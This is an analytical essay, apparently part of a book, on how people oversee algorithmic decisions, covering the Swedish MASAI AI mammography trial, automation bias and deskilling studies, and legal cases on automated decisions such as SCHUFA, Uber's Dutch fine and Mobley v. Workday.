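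Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the final result in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The AI group had 82 interval cancers (1.55 per 1,000 women) and the control group had 93 (1.76 per 1,000). The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial doesn't show that AI reduced interval cancers.

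The researchers had instead planned a non-inferiority test, which checks whether a new method could be worse than the old one by more than a margin chosen in advance. The margin here was 20%, or up to 35 extra interval cancers per 100,000 women at the control group's rate. The upper end of the confidence interval was an 18% increase, so AI-supported reading passed, but it would have failed with a margin of 15%.

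Choosing the margin, like choosing a threshold, is a value judgement about how many extra missed cancers would be tolerable in return for saving almost half of the radiologists' readings. Passing the test means that AI-supported reading is unlikely to be much worse than double reading. Lund University's headline, "Fewer missed cancer cases", claims more than the data support. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, calls the reduction nonsignificant but still expects AI to have a role in screening.

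Gommers and colleagues also report sensitivity, the share of known cancers that screening found. It was 80.5% with AI (338 of 420) and 73.8% without (262 of 355), a statistically significant difference. This difference is hard to interpret because random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers, yet the AI group had 65 more known cancers. Its radiologists found 76 more at screening, and only 11 fewer appeared afterwards.

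Some of those 65 extra cancers are probably ones that standard reading would have found at the next screening, and finding them earlier may well help. Others could be overdiagnosis, and some of the gap could be chance. The types of cancer found are mixed evidence about overdiagnosis. Radiologists in the AI group found more of some aggressive types and no more of the lowest-grade in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and are most often associated with overdiagnosis. But 33 of the extra cancers were grade I invasive tumours, the least aggressive grade. Results from the next round of screening would help, because radiologists should then find fewer cancers in the AI group if AI mostly led to earlier detection.

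### When the AI is wrong

MASAI measured the overall effect of the system, including any cases where it misled a radiologist. Laboratory experiments can isolate those cases. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for describing breast images. Each mammogram came with a rating supposedly made by an AI system. The first ten ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

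| Radiologists | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years of practice, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the radiological society that published the study. Experience helped, but even these radiologists got more than half of the misleading cases wrong.

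The supposed AI was wrong in 30% of the last 40 cases. The formula for human review from the first section gives an error rate of about 29% with review by very experienced radiologists and about 38% with review by inexperienced ones. The inexperienced radiologists would therefore make fewer errors if they copied every suggestion.

The study's AI was wrong 30% of the time, which is much worse than anything a screening programme should buy, and no patient's treatment depended on the radiologists' answers. The table also doesn't show how the radiologists would have rated the same images without the AI's suggestions. The study is good evidence that automation bias affects experienced specialists, but we can't estimate from it how many cancers they would miss in practice.

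AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a pilot study led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham, in which ten readers examined 60 cases unaided and again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. For the cancers that the tool had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the tool. Eye tracking showed that they also looked at these images slightly less closely. The readers correctly cleared more of the tool's false alarms when they used it (39%) than when they read unaided (21%).

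If the AI's silence makes readers miss cancers, how did MASAI find more of them? The answer probably lies in how seldom the software misses a cancer. Suppose 100 women have cancer and the software flags 90 of them. For the other ten, the reader's chance of finding the cancer falls from 71% to 39%, which costs about three cancers. If the software helps radiologists find four more cancers among the 90 it flagged, screening still comes out ahead. (The example leaves out the loss of the second reader, which would make the cost somewhat higher.)

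Even if the programme as a whole finds more cancers, though, a woman whose cancer the software overlooks may be worse off than she would have been with two unaided radiologists. Chen's team suggests that manufacturers should focus on avoiding missed cancers, since readers can often dismiss false alarms.

### Should people and AI work on the same case?

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues asked radiologists to assess chest X-rays with and without AI predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. On average, seeing the predictions didn't improve their assessments, even though the AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists. The AI's predictions tended to help when they were confident and to do harm when they were uncertain. The clinical history, which the AI didn't have, did improve the radiologists'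 assessments.

The researchers found that radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own view, which is the opposite of automation bias. The radiologists also mistakenly treated the prediction as independent evidence, although it was based on the same image they had examined.

Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of a disease, or odds of one to nine. A shadow on the X-ray makes the odds nine times higher, so the chance is now 50%. The AI has detected the same shadow and reports a high risk. A radiologist who counts this report as new evidence multiplies the odds by nine again and arrives at 90%, even though the AI's report contains no new information.

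Agarwal and colleagues found that, because of these mistakes, it was usually best for either a radiologist or the AI to handle a case alone, and only rarely for a radiologist to use AI assistance. This fits the review formula, since a reviewer can seldom improve on an AI that is confident and nearly always right. When the AI is unsure, hiding its prediction from the radiologist prevents it from misleading them.

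The conclusion depends on the mistakes continuing, and better training or a better display might reduce them. MASAI also shows that a radiologist working with AI can do at least as well as two radiologists without it. But the trial had no AI-only group, so it can't show whether the radiologists improved on the software.

ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, comes closer to that comparison. Radiologists and an AI system assessed the same women's images. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of the field, one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, and AI as the only initial reader found 2% fewer. Both results passed a non-inferiority test. Even in the second arrangement, radiologists met to decide whether to recall each woman whose images the AI scored above a set threshold.

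A programme could go further than MASAI and let the software clear low-risk images without a radiologist reading them. Transpara's makers calibrated it to give about 70% of images a score of 7 or less, so radiologists would have far fewer images to read. MASAI doesn't show that this would be safe, because a radiologist read every image in the trial. Giving the software that much authority would require a new trial that counts interval cancers.

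### Loss of skill

Doctors who get used to AI may become worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to point out adenomas. It compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system arrived and the three months after.

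Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before, and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The 19 doctors were all experienced, so a drop of six percentage points in such a short time would be alarming if AI caused it.

The study was observational, however, and other things may have changed at the same time. The total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more rushed. The patients may also have differed in ways that the study's adjustments missed. In the later period, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients even when they used the AI, which is lower than their unaided rate before it arrived. This suggests that something other than lost skill contributed. The study justifies a longer trial, but it is weak evidence that three months with AI made these doctors worse.

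Loss of skill could also have distorted MASAI's results. The same 16 radiologists read images for both groups, rolling a die before each session to decide which group's images to read. If using the AI had made them worse at reading without it, they would have done worse in the control group, and the AI would have looked better than it was. There is no sign of a large effect, since the control group's detection rate was 5.1 per 1,000 women in the interim results and 5.0 in the full results.

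In the long term, radiologists may get too little practice. The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* suggest that each reader examine between 3,500 and 11,000 mammograms a year. With 44% fewer readings, a radiologist who now does 5,000 a year would do about 2,800, unless the programme employed fewer readers or screened more women. New radiologists would also learn with the AI's score on the screen. All but two of MASAI's radiologists had more than five years' experience, so the trial provides little evidence about people who train that way.

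### Why this evidence exists

Predictions are easier to verify in cancer screening than in courts or welfare offices. A laboratory can examine tissue from a recalled woman and establish whether she has cancer. A removal order or a new arrest is much weaker evidence of whether a prediction was correct.

Researchers can also find out what happened to the women who were not recalled. The selective labels problem is milder here than in bail decisions, because sending a woman home doesn't prevent a missed cancer from appearing later. A cancer that does appear enters the cancer registry whether or not the software flagged her. The follow-up is still incomplete, since a slow-growing cancer may take more than two years to show.

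The Swedish researchers ran the trial while double reading was still standard, so they had a control group. Once every clinic in a country uses a system, withholding it from half of the patients is much harder. The trials in Dane County and Larimer County show that courts and child-protection agencies can run such comparisons too.

Some institutions have too few cases to run a trial like MASAI, which needed about 100,000 women to measure an outcome that affects fewer than two in 1,000. Killings among the women in Spain's VioGén system are about 12 times rarer, so a trial of similar precision would need more than a million women, roughly ten times the number of active cases.

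### Who is liable for a missed cancer

Radiologists made the final decision in MASAI, so the ordinary rules on medical injury still apply. In Sweden, healthcare providers must carry patient insurance, which can compensate a patient for an avoidable injury without proof that anyone was negligent. In England, an NHS trust is generally liable for the negligence of its employees. A manufacturer may also be liable if its software is defective, but a patient could not prove a defect just by showing that the software missed her cancer.

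A missed cancer doesn't prove that a radiologist was negligent, because competent radiologists miss some. The usual test is whether a competent reader would have seen it, but this is harder to apply with AI triage. Suppose a woman gets a score of 4, low enough that only one radiologist reads her scan. That radiologist clears her, but a second would have spotted the tumour. The radiologist may have done nothing wrong, and the software may have worked as well as its makers promised. The tumour was missed because the programme had decided, for good reasons, to give all low-scoring women one reader. A no-fault scheme like Sweden's seems better suited to such cases than a search for a negligent individual, though it too has to decide whether the injury was avoidable.

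A large UK trial called EDITH is testing AI in the national screening programme. The University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026) tells women that the sponsors have insurance for the study and that at least two human experts make the final decisions about cancer detection. It also says that one expert will check the images when the AI rates the likelihood of cancer as low. If a cancer is missed, it could therefore be the case that only one person had checked the woman's images.

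### What screening programmes have decided

As of July 2026, the European Commission's guidelines suggested using AI to support two radiologists but advised against single reading, in which one radiologist works with AI. In the MASAI trial, 92% of the women in the AI group received single reading. The guidelines rate the certainty of the evidence for both recommendations as very low. According to the European Commission's *Working groups* page, the expert panel made its decision on AI in July 2023, a month before MASAI's first results. The advice against single reading therefore no longer reflects the available evidence, though a panel could still reach the same conclusion today if it wanted a second trial first.

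New national guidelines in Italy suggest using AI to decide which mammograms need two readers, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence revolutionises mammography screening*. The guidelines are not binding, and they still advise against replacing the second reader with AI. Many Swedish regions have already begun to use AI-supported screening, according to Lund University. Lång describes the bar for getting started as "rather low", since a clinic mainly has to connect the software to its existing computer systems. Easy adoption makes local checks more important, because the MASAI trial tested one AI product with one make of mammography machine in Sweden, where radiologists recall few women for further tests.

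Results from other countries are encouraging but less reliable. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* cites the German PRAIM study of 463,094 women, in which radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, with a similar recall rate. Denmark's programme also found more cancers after it introduced AI, with fewer false positives. Neither country assigned women at random, so differences between the women or the radiologists could explain some of the improvement.

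The UK chose to run its own trial, EDITH, first. It is planned to include 660,000 women at about 30 centres, according to ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), the trial's registry entry. The trial will compare standard double reading with two ways of using AI. In one, AI replaces the second reader. In the other, it decides whether one or two people read the images, as in MASAI. Images with a very high AI score always go to further review by human experts, so a single radiologist can't dismiss the AI's strongest warnings. Each centre also has a short introductory period in which two experts read every image and the AI may read it too.

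Recruitment for the trial has started in Cambridge, according to NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*. Stephen Harden, president of the Royal College of Radiologists, told LBC's *NHS invites first women to breast cancer screening using AI* that the trial could free up radiologists' time but "won't be a quick fix" for the shortage. More than a fifth of the UK's breast radiologists are due to retire by 2030.

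EDITH's first analysis will cover cancers found and women recalled. The count of interval cancers will come later. The NHS screens women every three years, compared with every 18 months to two years in Sweden, so a missed cancer has longer to grow before the next screening. If the NHS adopts AI triage on the first results alone, it will be relying on Swedish data for interval cancers, the outcome that matters most.

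## How law decides whether a score or a person made the decision

A radiologist read every woman's mammograms in the Swedish screening trial, so nobody could say that the software had decided alone. People do argue about this in lending, hiring and platform work, because some legal rights exist only when a machine makes the decision. A woman refused a loan may have a right to an explanation if a score decided her case, but not if a loan officer did. A company that uses a score therefore has a reason to name an employee who signed something as the decision-maker, and the company that sold the score has a reason to name its customer.

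### Article 22 and the credit score

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One example in the GDPR's preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

A company or public body may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorizes them, or if the person has explicitly consented. All three cases require safeguards. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, the person must at least be able to give their own view, contest the result and have a human intervene.

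The word "solely" offers an obvious way to avoid the rule, and the German credit agency SCHUFA tried to use it. SCHUFA estimates how likely people are to repay a loan by comparing them with others who have similar characteristics, and sells the estimates to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman called OQ in the case after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data behind that information and to erase some entries she said were wrong. According to the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the inputs and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

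If that defence had worked, OQ could not have made anyone explain her score. The duty to explain automated decisions would not have applied to SCHUFA, because legally it would have made no decision. The lender had made a decision but couldn't explain a formula it had never seen.

On 7 December 2023, the CJEU, the EU's highest court, held that producing a score is itself an automated decision when the recipient "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Article 22 of the GDPR therefore prohibits the score unless an exception applies, even if no one complains.

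The court reached this result by treating the agency's score, rather than the bank's refusal, as the decision. A loan officer's involvement is a reason to say that the refusal wasn't solely automated, but a computer produces the score before the officer is involved. The officer's behaviour then matters only to whether the score significantly affected the applicant, which is easier to show if the officer nearly always follows the score. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the court based its ruling on the agency's real authority rather than the bank's formal authority.

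SCHUFA had a reasonable argument that the bank made the decision. An agency that reports a 12% chance of default is making a forecast, and the bank chooses the threshold above which it refuses to lend. That choice depends on how the bank weighs a bad loan against a lost customer, which SCHUFA doesn't know. So a person at the bank did decide something, but probably months earlier and about a general rule rather than about OQ. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, also questioned whether a score can count as a decision. The court's best argument is the practical one that only the agency can explain the score, so treating the score as mere preparation would have let everyone avoid the duty to explain it.

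### How strong is "strongly"?

The CJEU set no numerical threshold for how much a bank must rely on a score before the score counts as the decision. Verfassungsblog notes that the court relied on the German court's description, which said that a poor score leads a bank to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

A high refusal rate among applicants with poor scores can overstate how much a bank relies on the score, because the bank might have refused many of them anyway. Suppose a bank refuses 960 of 1,000 such applicants. Many also have low incomes and large debts, and the bank might have refused 900 of those 960 without seeing any score. The score would then have changed only 60 decisions. Spanish officers' near-total acceptance of VioGén ratings can overstate their reliance for the same reason.

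A better test would compare applicants just above and just below the bank's cut-off, as Albright did with Kentucky defendants. Their finances are nearly the same, so if the bank refuses 30% of those just above the cut-off and 95% of those just below it, the score is causing the difference. Banks have the records to do this, but applicants and the agency don't.

The ruling also makes an agency's legal position depend on what its customers do. If one bank follows SCHUFA's score almost automatically and another treats it as one of ten considerations, the same score for the same applicant is a decision at the first bank but may not be at the second. A bank could try to help the agency by adding a rule to its procedures that staff must consider the whole file, but the rule wouldn't show whether they actually do so, which is again a question of real authority.

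The Wisconsin Supreme Court had made a similar distinction in *Loomis*, but it accepted the judge's statement that the score had not changed the sentence, while the CJEU looked at how lenders generally behave.

The CJEU left the German court to decide whether German law authorizes scoring. The German court had serious doubts, because the relevant statute covers using a score but not producing one. Other authorities have since applied Article 22 to credit checks. *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), an article in the marketing trade publication PPC Land, reports that Austria's regulator ruled some automated credit scores unlawful in September 2025. It also reports that a German court ordered SCHUFA to explain individual calculations that November. In August 2026 a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar company that ran automated credit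 checks on people before visiting their homes.

### What explanation the person gets

Once a score counts as an automated decision, the person scored can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU explained what this means in a second case, from Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her as unable to pay.

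According to the judgment on BAILII, a free legal database, Dun & Bradstreet told her little about its profiling. It said that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The score it disclosed suggested that her credit was very good, although its actual profiling had led to the refusal. An Austrian court held in 2019 that the company had broken the GDPR, but the authority responsible for enforcing that decision said the company had already told her enough.

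An expert appointed by the court in Vienna thought the woman needed the personal data used, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different people get the same value. The expert thought the company should also give her a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether the explanation was true.

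The CJEU ruled in February 2025 that the company must describe the procedure it actually applied, so the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. According to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the judgment, it may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because few people could understand it. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to the regulator or a court, which weighs both sides' interests. Austria could not keep a rule that generally let trade secrets override the right of access.

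Telling people what would have changed the result is useful, but the company can choose which change to mention. Suppose a customer needs 500 points and has 480. An old bill recorded as unpaid lowers her score by 30 points, her recent move lowers it by 25, and she would gain 20 if she were five years older. The company could truthfully say that she would have passed if she were older, which gives her nothing to challenge. If it mentions the bill, she may be able to show that she paid it. A good explanation would list all three factors and the records they came from.

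This kind of explanation mainly helps with mistakes in the data, which Allegheny County's call screeners could also catch. If the unpaid bill is real but the customer would still have paid €10 every month, the explanation can't reveal the error. She would have to persuade someone that she differs from other people with unpaid bills, and that person would need the power to give her the contract.

The Austrian customer also had reason to doubt the explanation she received. The ruling lets a regulator or court see material that the company won't show her, which is probably the only realistic way to check an explanation without publishing the formula. This check works only if the regulator has someone who can recalculate the score.

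### Uber's automatic suspensions

Uber's case was simpler because the Dutch data protection authority found that no human was involved. The company's software tracked customer ratings and checked for signs of fraud, such as taking needless detours that raised the fare or accepting trips without intending to complete them. Between 2018 and 2022, a suspicion of fraud or a low rating could automatically suspend a driver's account, and persistently low ratings could close it permanently, according to the European Data Protection Board's summary of the decision, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Drivers lost their income from Uber while suspended.

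A complaint by 171 French drivers, brought through the human rights group Ligue des droits de l'Homme, started the investigation of Uber. The case passed to the Netherlands because Uber has its European headquarters there. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined the company €824,990,000 for making solely automated decisions and for not telling drivers enough about them. France's data protection regulator, CNIL, worked with the Dutch authority on the case. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) attributes the finding to the "complete absence of human intervention" in the process. The Dutch authority says Uber has since stopped the violations.

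Uber disputes both the facts and the size of the fine. According to Sterling's Reuters report, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company says its policies include human review and a chance to dispute suspensions. It also says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never automated a permanent deactivation. This last claim contradicts the regulator on the most serious point, which the appeal may have to settle.

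The disagreement about temporary suspensions is mostly about timing. Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, said that a person should have looked at the decisions first. Suppose the software suspends 1,000 drivers for suspected fraud, 200 of them wrongly, and staff clear all 200 three days later. Those 200 drivers have still lost a total of 600 days of work. If staff reviewed each case before the suspension, they would lose none, but the 800 dishonest drivers could cheat passengers for up to three more days. Uber could reduce the harm of suspending drivers first by paying those it clears for the days they lost.

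Uber also argues that the fine is disproportionate because few drivers were affected. It says it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. The fine comes to about €6.5 million for each of them, but the count covers only one of the years in question and excludes drivers the software suspended for suspected fraud. The Dutch authority has not published a total, according to PPC Land, so outsiders can't tell how widespread the harm was.

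The authority based the fine on Uber's turnover rather than on the drivers' losses. EU law allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide annual turnover, and Uber's was about €44.5 billion in 2025. The fine is about 1.85% of that, a little under half the maximum. Drivers don't receive any of it, though the Swiss group PersonalData.io is preparing a class action seeking compensation for them, Sterling reports.

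Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final decision. A successful appeal would not be unusual. One analysis cited by PPC Land found that nearly 40% of the €7.1 billion in fines announced under the GDPR had been annulled or was still being challenged.

A rival could respond to the finding against Uber by hiring someone to approve 500 suspensions an hour, so that human intervention was no longer completely absent. The Dutch authority anticipated this in draft guidance in 2025, where it argued that a reviewer must have real authority to overrule the software and must use it when there is good reason to. Uber's case didn't test that standard, because the authority found no reviewers.

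### Mobley v. Workday

SCHUFA said its customers made the decisions, and Workday, a US company that sells hiring software, has said much the same. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's software and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In 2023 he sued Workday, rather than the employers, in federal court in California. He argues that its tools screen out applicants because of race, age and disability.

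Workday replied that it only provides software. On this view, plaintiffs should sue the employers, because they choose their own criteria and decide whom to hire.

The federal laws against discrimination in hiring apply to employers and employment agencies, and their definition of an employer includes its agents. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin ruled that Workday was not an employment agency but could be liable as an agent. Mobley had plausibly claimed that employers handed Workday a traditional part of hiring, rejecting some applicants and advancing others. Lin did not decide whether the software had discriminated against anyone.

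Unlike Article 22, the agency theory of Workday's liability doesn't require Workday to have made the whole decision. A human recruiter at an outside firm who throws out older people's applications can be an agent even if the employer interviews everyone left and makes the final choice. The same goes for software, because an employer that carefully considers the 20 applicants it receives still makes no decision about the 500 the software never showed it.

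The judge also dismissed Mobley's claim that Workday discriminated on purpose. That left the claim of disparate impact, which means that a practice disproportionately excludes a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. A court can decide this claim without asking what software intends. The evidence would come from comparing how the tools treated large numbers of applicants, not from one applicant's file.

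In May 2025 the judge let the age claim proceed as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 and over could join. Workday had objected that their situations were too different, because they had applied to different employers for different jobs. She thought they shared one important question, which was whether Workday's recommendation system disadvantaged older applicants. Workday told the court that its software had been used to reject about 1.1 billion applications in the period concerned. That number includes far more than the rejections a recommendation caused, but it gives an idea of how hard it would be to notify everyone.

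Suing the vendor makes particular sense when many employers share a tool. Suppose ten employers each have a 30% chance of wrongly rejecting a qualified woman. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is about six in a million. If they all use the same tool with the same settings, and it makes the same mistake every time, the chance is 30%. But employers use different settings, so the risk is somewhere in between. No employer can see that the other nine have also rejected her.

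Workday's defence should still carry some weight when a rejection follows from an employer's own rule. If a warehouse requires a forklift licence and the software removes everyone without one, the employer made the choice. If the software ranks applicants by how closely they resemble the current staff, the vendor has designed part of the choice, and the employer may not know that the ranking favours younger people. Workday and its customers hold most of the records needed to tell these situations apart.

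### California's corroboration rule

California takes another approach in SB 947, which was signed on 30 September 2026 and takes effect on 1 July 2027. The law covers employers' use of automated systems in decisions such as disciplining or firing workers. An employer that "primarily relies" on a system's output must corroborate it. The law provides for penalties but gives workers no right to sue under it, so a worker who suspects a breach depends on the state to act.

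On an ordinary reading, an employer primarily relies on a score when the score counts for more than everything else the employer considered. This test covers more decisions than Article 22's "solely", so an employer couldn't escape the duty just by having a manager sign the dismissal letter. But primary reliance may be no easier to prove, because the manager's account of her own reasons is usually the only direct evidence, and she may sincerely believe she would have fired the worker anyway.

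The value of the rule depends on what counts as corroboration. Suppose a warehouse uses software that scores packers from their handheld scanner logs, and it flags one packer as too slow. Her manager opens her log, sees very few scans and concludes that the log confirms the score. But if her scanner had been failing to record half of her packages, the score would still agree with the log, even though both were wrong.

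Evidence corroborates a flag only if it is more likely to turn up when the flag is right than when the flag is wrong. Suppose software flags 100 packers as slow. Of these, 70 really are slow, 20 have faulty scanners, and ten have scores that the software miscalculated. A floor supervisor who hasn't seen the scores would call 80% of the slow packers slow, and 20% of the others.

| Check before firing | Slow packers still flagged | Others still flagged | Share of flags that are right |
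|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 30 | 70% |
| Scan log | 70 | 20 | 78% |
| Supervisor | 56 | 6 | 90% |

The scan log reveals the ten miscalculated scores, much as records on another screen helped Allegheny's staff notice wrong scores. But it can't be used to clear packers whose scanners were faulty. The supervisor clears most of the wrongly flagged packers, but she also clears 14 who were slow, which the employer may mind.

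The supervisor's opinion isn't independent if she sees the score first. She might remember the packer's bad days more easily, or decide it is safer not to disagree with the score. An employer that wanted a real check would record her opinion, with the date, before showing her the score. It would also ask the packer, who is most likely to know about a broken scanner.

Data from a different program may not be independent either. If a second system reads the same scanners, its agreement is no evidence that the scanner data is right. For Uber, passengers' written complaints would be partly independent of their star ratings because they describe what happened, but they would still reflect any prejudice those passengers had. Corroboration with data from the same system therefore independently checks the arithmetic and very little else. Regulators could make this clear when they enforce SB 947.

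### The UK's looser rule

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but relaxed its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. In the EU, solely automated decisions with significant effects are unlawful unless one of the three exceptions applies. A British company can now also rely on its "legitimate interests", according to *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) by the law firm Mills & Reeve. The company must tell people about the automated decisions and let them contest the result, including through human review. Stricter conditions still apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

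Mills & Reeve caution that Uber's process might not have been lawful in Britain. Drivers would still have been entitled to information and to a person who could reconsider the decision.

The change matters because review on request helps only those who request it. In the US figures on nursing facilities, patients and their providers appealed 18% of denials. If 18% of 1,000 people wrongly refused by a British company asked for a review, and the reviewer corrected every mistake, 820 wrong refusals would remain. A reviewer who checked every case beforehand and caught only 40% of the mistakes would leave 600. Checking every case would cost more and would overturn some correct decisions, so the British rule may be reasonable where mistakes are rare or easy to put right. It is harder to defend where people can't afford to wait for a correction.

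People also have to know that they can ask for human intervention. Even after the childcare benefits scandal, nearly two in five Dutch residents did not know they had this right, according to a survey by the Dutch authority reported by PPC Land.

### What makes human involvement meaningful

The UK act treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. So a decision still counts as solely automated if a person merely passes on a score.

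Guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, makes the test more specific. Reviewers must weigh the system's recommendation instead of applying it routinely. They need the authority and competence to go against it, and they should consider other relevant factors as well as the system's input data. The Dutch authority's draft contains much the same requirements.

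These are sensible requirements, but an institution can meet most of them on paper without its reviewers changing any decisions. At naviHealth, doctors could approve more days in a nursing facility, but former staff described pressure from caseloads and a performance target. To detect this kind of pressure, a regulator would need to ask how many minutes reviewers have for each case and what happens to them if they disagree often, as well as whether they are allowed to disagree.

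A reviewer who can't realistically disagree with the score may still have to answer for the outcome. Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". An institution can use the same reviewer to avoid the rules on automated decisions and to take the blame when a decision goes wrong.

The Dutch draft goes beyond giving reviewers formal powers by requiring them to overrule the system when that is justified. To check whether they do, a regulator has to know which outputs were wrong, not just how many the reviewers overrode.

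### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act avoids part of this problem, because its duties apply to high-risk systems whether or not a person makes the final decision. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and access to public benefits. The act exempts systems that perform only a preparatory task, but not if they are on its list of high-risk uses and profile people, so a credit agency could not use the exemption to repeat SCHUFA's old defence.

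Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, the organization using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

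Awareness is probably the weakest of these protections. Skitka's students knew that their aid could fail and still followed most of its wrong instructions. The duty to provide support could do more, if regulators interpret it to include enough time to check. Article 14 itself does not require anyone to measure whether overseers correct more errors than they introduce.

Article 86 gives a person the right to an explanation of a decision based on a high-risk system's output, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organization that made the decision must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right also covers decisions that are only partly automated, so a bank can't avoid it by showing that a loan officer took part. It applies only where other EU law doesn't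 already provide such a right.

Suppose a loan officer refuses a man after reading his file and a credit score. Under Article 86 the bank should tell him whether the score was decisive or one consideration among several. The bank may still be unable to tell him why the score was low. He would have to ask the agency for that explanation and show that the bank had drawn strongly on the score. The bank's answer about the role of the score is the evidence he needs for that request. An honest answer might therefore create trouble for the bank's supplier, so the bank could be tempted to play down the score.

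The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems such as credit scoring and hiring tools, including the oversight requirements, until December 2027.

### Proposals to rewrite Article 22

Article 22 may also become looser. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed turning it from an individual right into a list of conditions under which solely automated decisions are allowed. The proposal was still under discussion when the Dutch authority fined Uber.

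The most important change concerns decisions necessary for a contract. Regulators have read "necessary" strictly, so a company that could reasonably have a person decide has trouble showing that it needs to automate. Under the proposal, as PPC Land describes it, a company would be allowed to leave the decision to a computer even if a human could have made it.

According to PPC Land, the analysis of Uber's conduct would have been different under the proposed text, which seems right. Uber could have argued that removing dishonest drivers was necessary for its contracts with the rest, and the regulator couldn't have objected that employees were available to do it. But Uber would still have had to inform drivers, and they would have kept their right to obtain human intervention and contest the decision. The regulator would then have had to find out whether Uber's reviewers restored the accounts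 of drivers who had done nothing wrong, and how long those drivers waited.

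## What the cases share and where they differ

| Case | Formal role of the system | How far people followed it | Do errors become visible? | Who bears them | Who answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US bail hearings | Score or recommendation; a judge decides | Large effect in Kentucky, small in Dane County, many overrides elsewhere | Bad releases do, needless detentions don't | Defendants and victims | Rarely anyone, though elected judges face voters |
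| Child protection in Allegheny County | Score, with a default action at each end; a supervisor decides | Staff investigated 61% of reports with the "mandatory" label | Wrong inputs often do, wrong forecasts seldom | Children and parents | Nobody so far |
| Partner violence in Spain | Minimum level of protection; officers can only raise it | Officers keep nearly all ratings | Attacks after a low rating do, needless protection doesn't | Women and their children | The Interior Ministry, which had to pay €180,000 after one killing |
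| US nursing care | Estimate of length of stay; a physician decides | Managers set a target within 1% of it | Mostly only on appeal | Patients and families | Nobody yet; a lawsuit is pending |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Choice of claims to check; an official decides | Unknown, because nobody measured it | Not for years | Parents | The cabinet, which resigned, and the finance minister, through a fine |
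| Breast cancer screening | Number of readers; a radiologist decides on recall | Radiologists recalled 39% of women with the highest-risk label | Most missed cancers do, overdiagnosis doesn't | Women | Ordinary rules on medical injury apply |
| Credit, platform work and hiring | From a score sold to lenders to automatic suspension | Almost total for poor credit scores, total for Uber's automatic suspensions | Seldom, because people see the refusal but not the reason | Applicants and drivers | Uber, which is appealing its fine; a lawsuit against Workday is pending |

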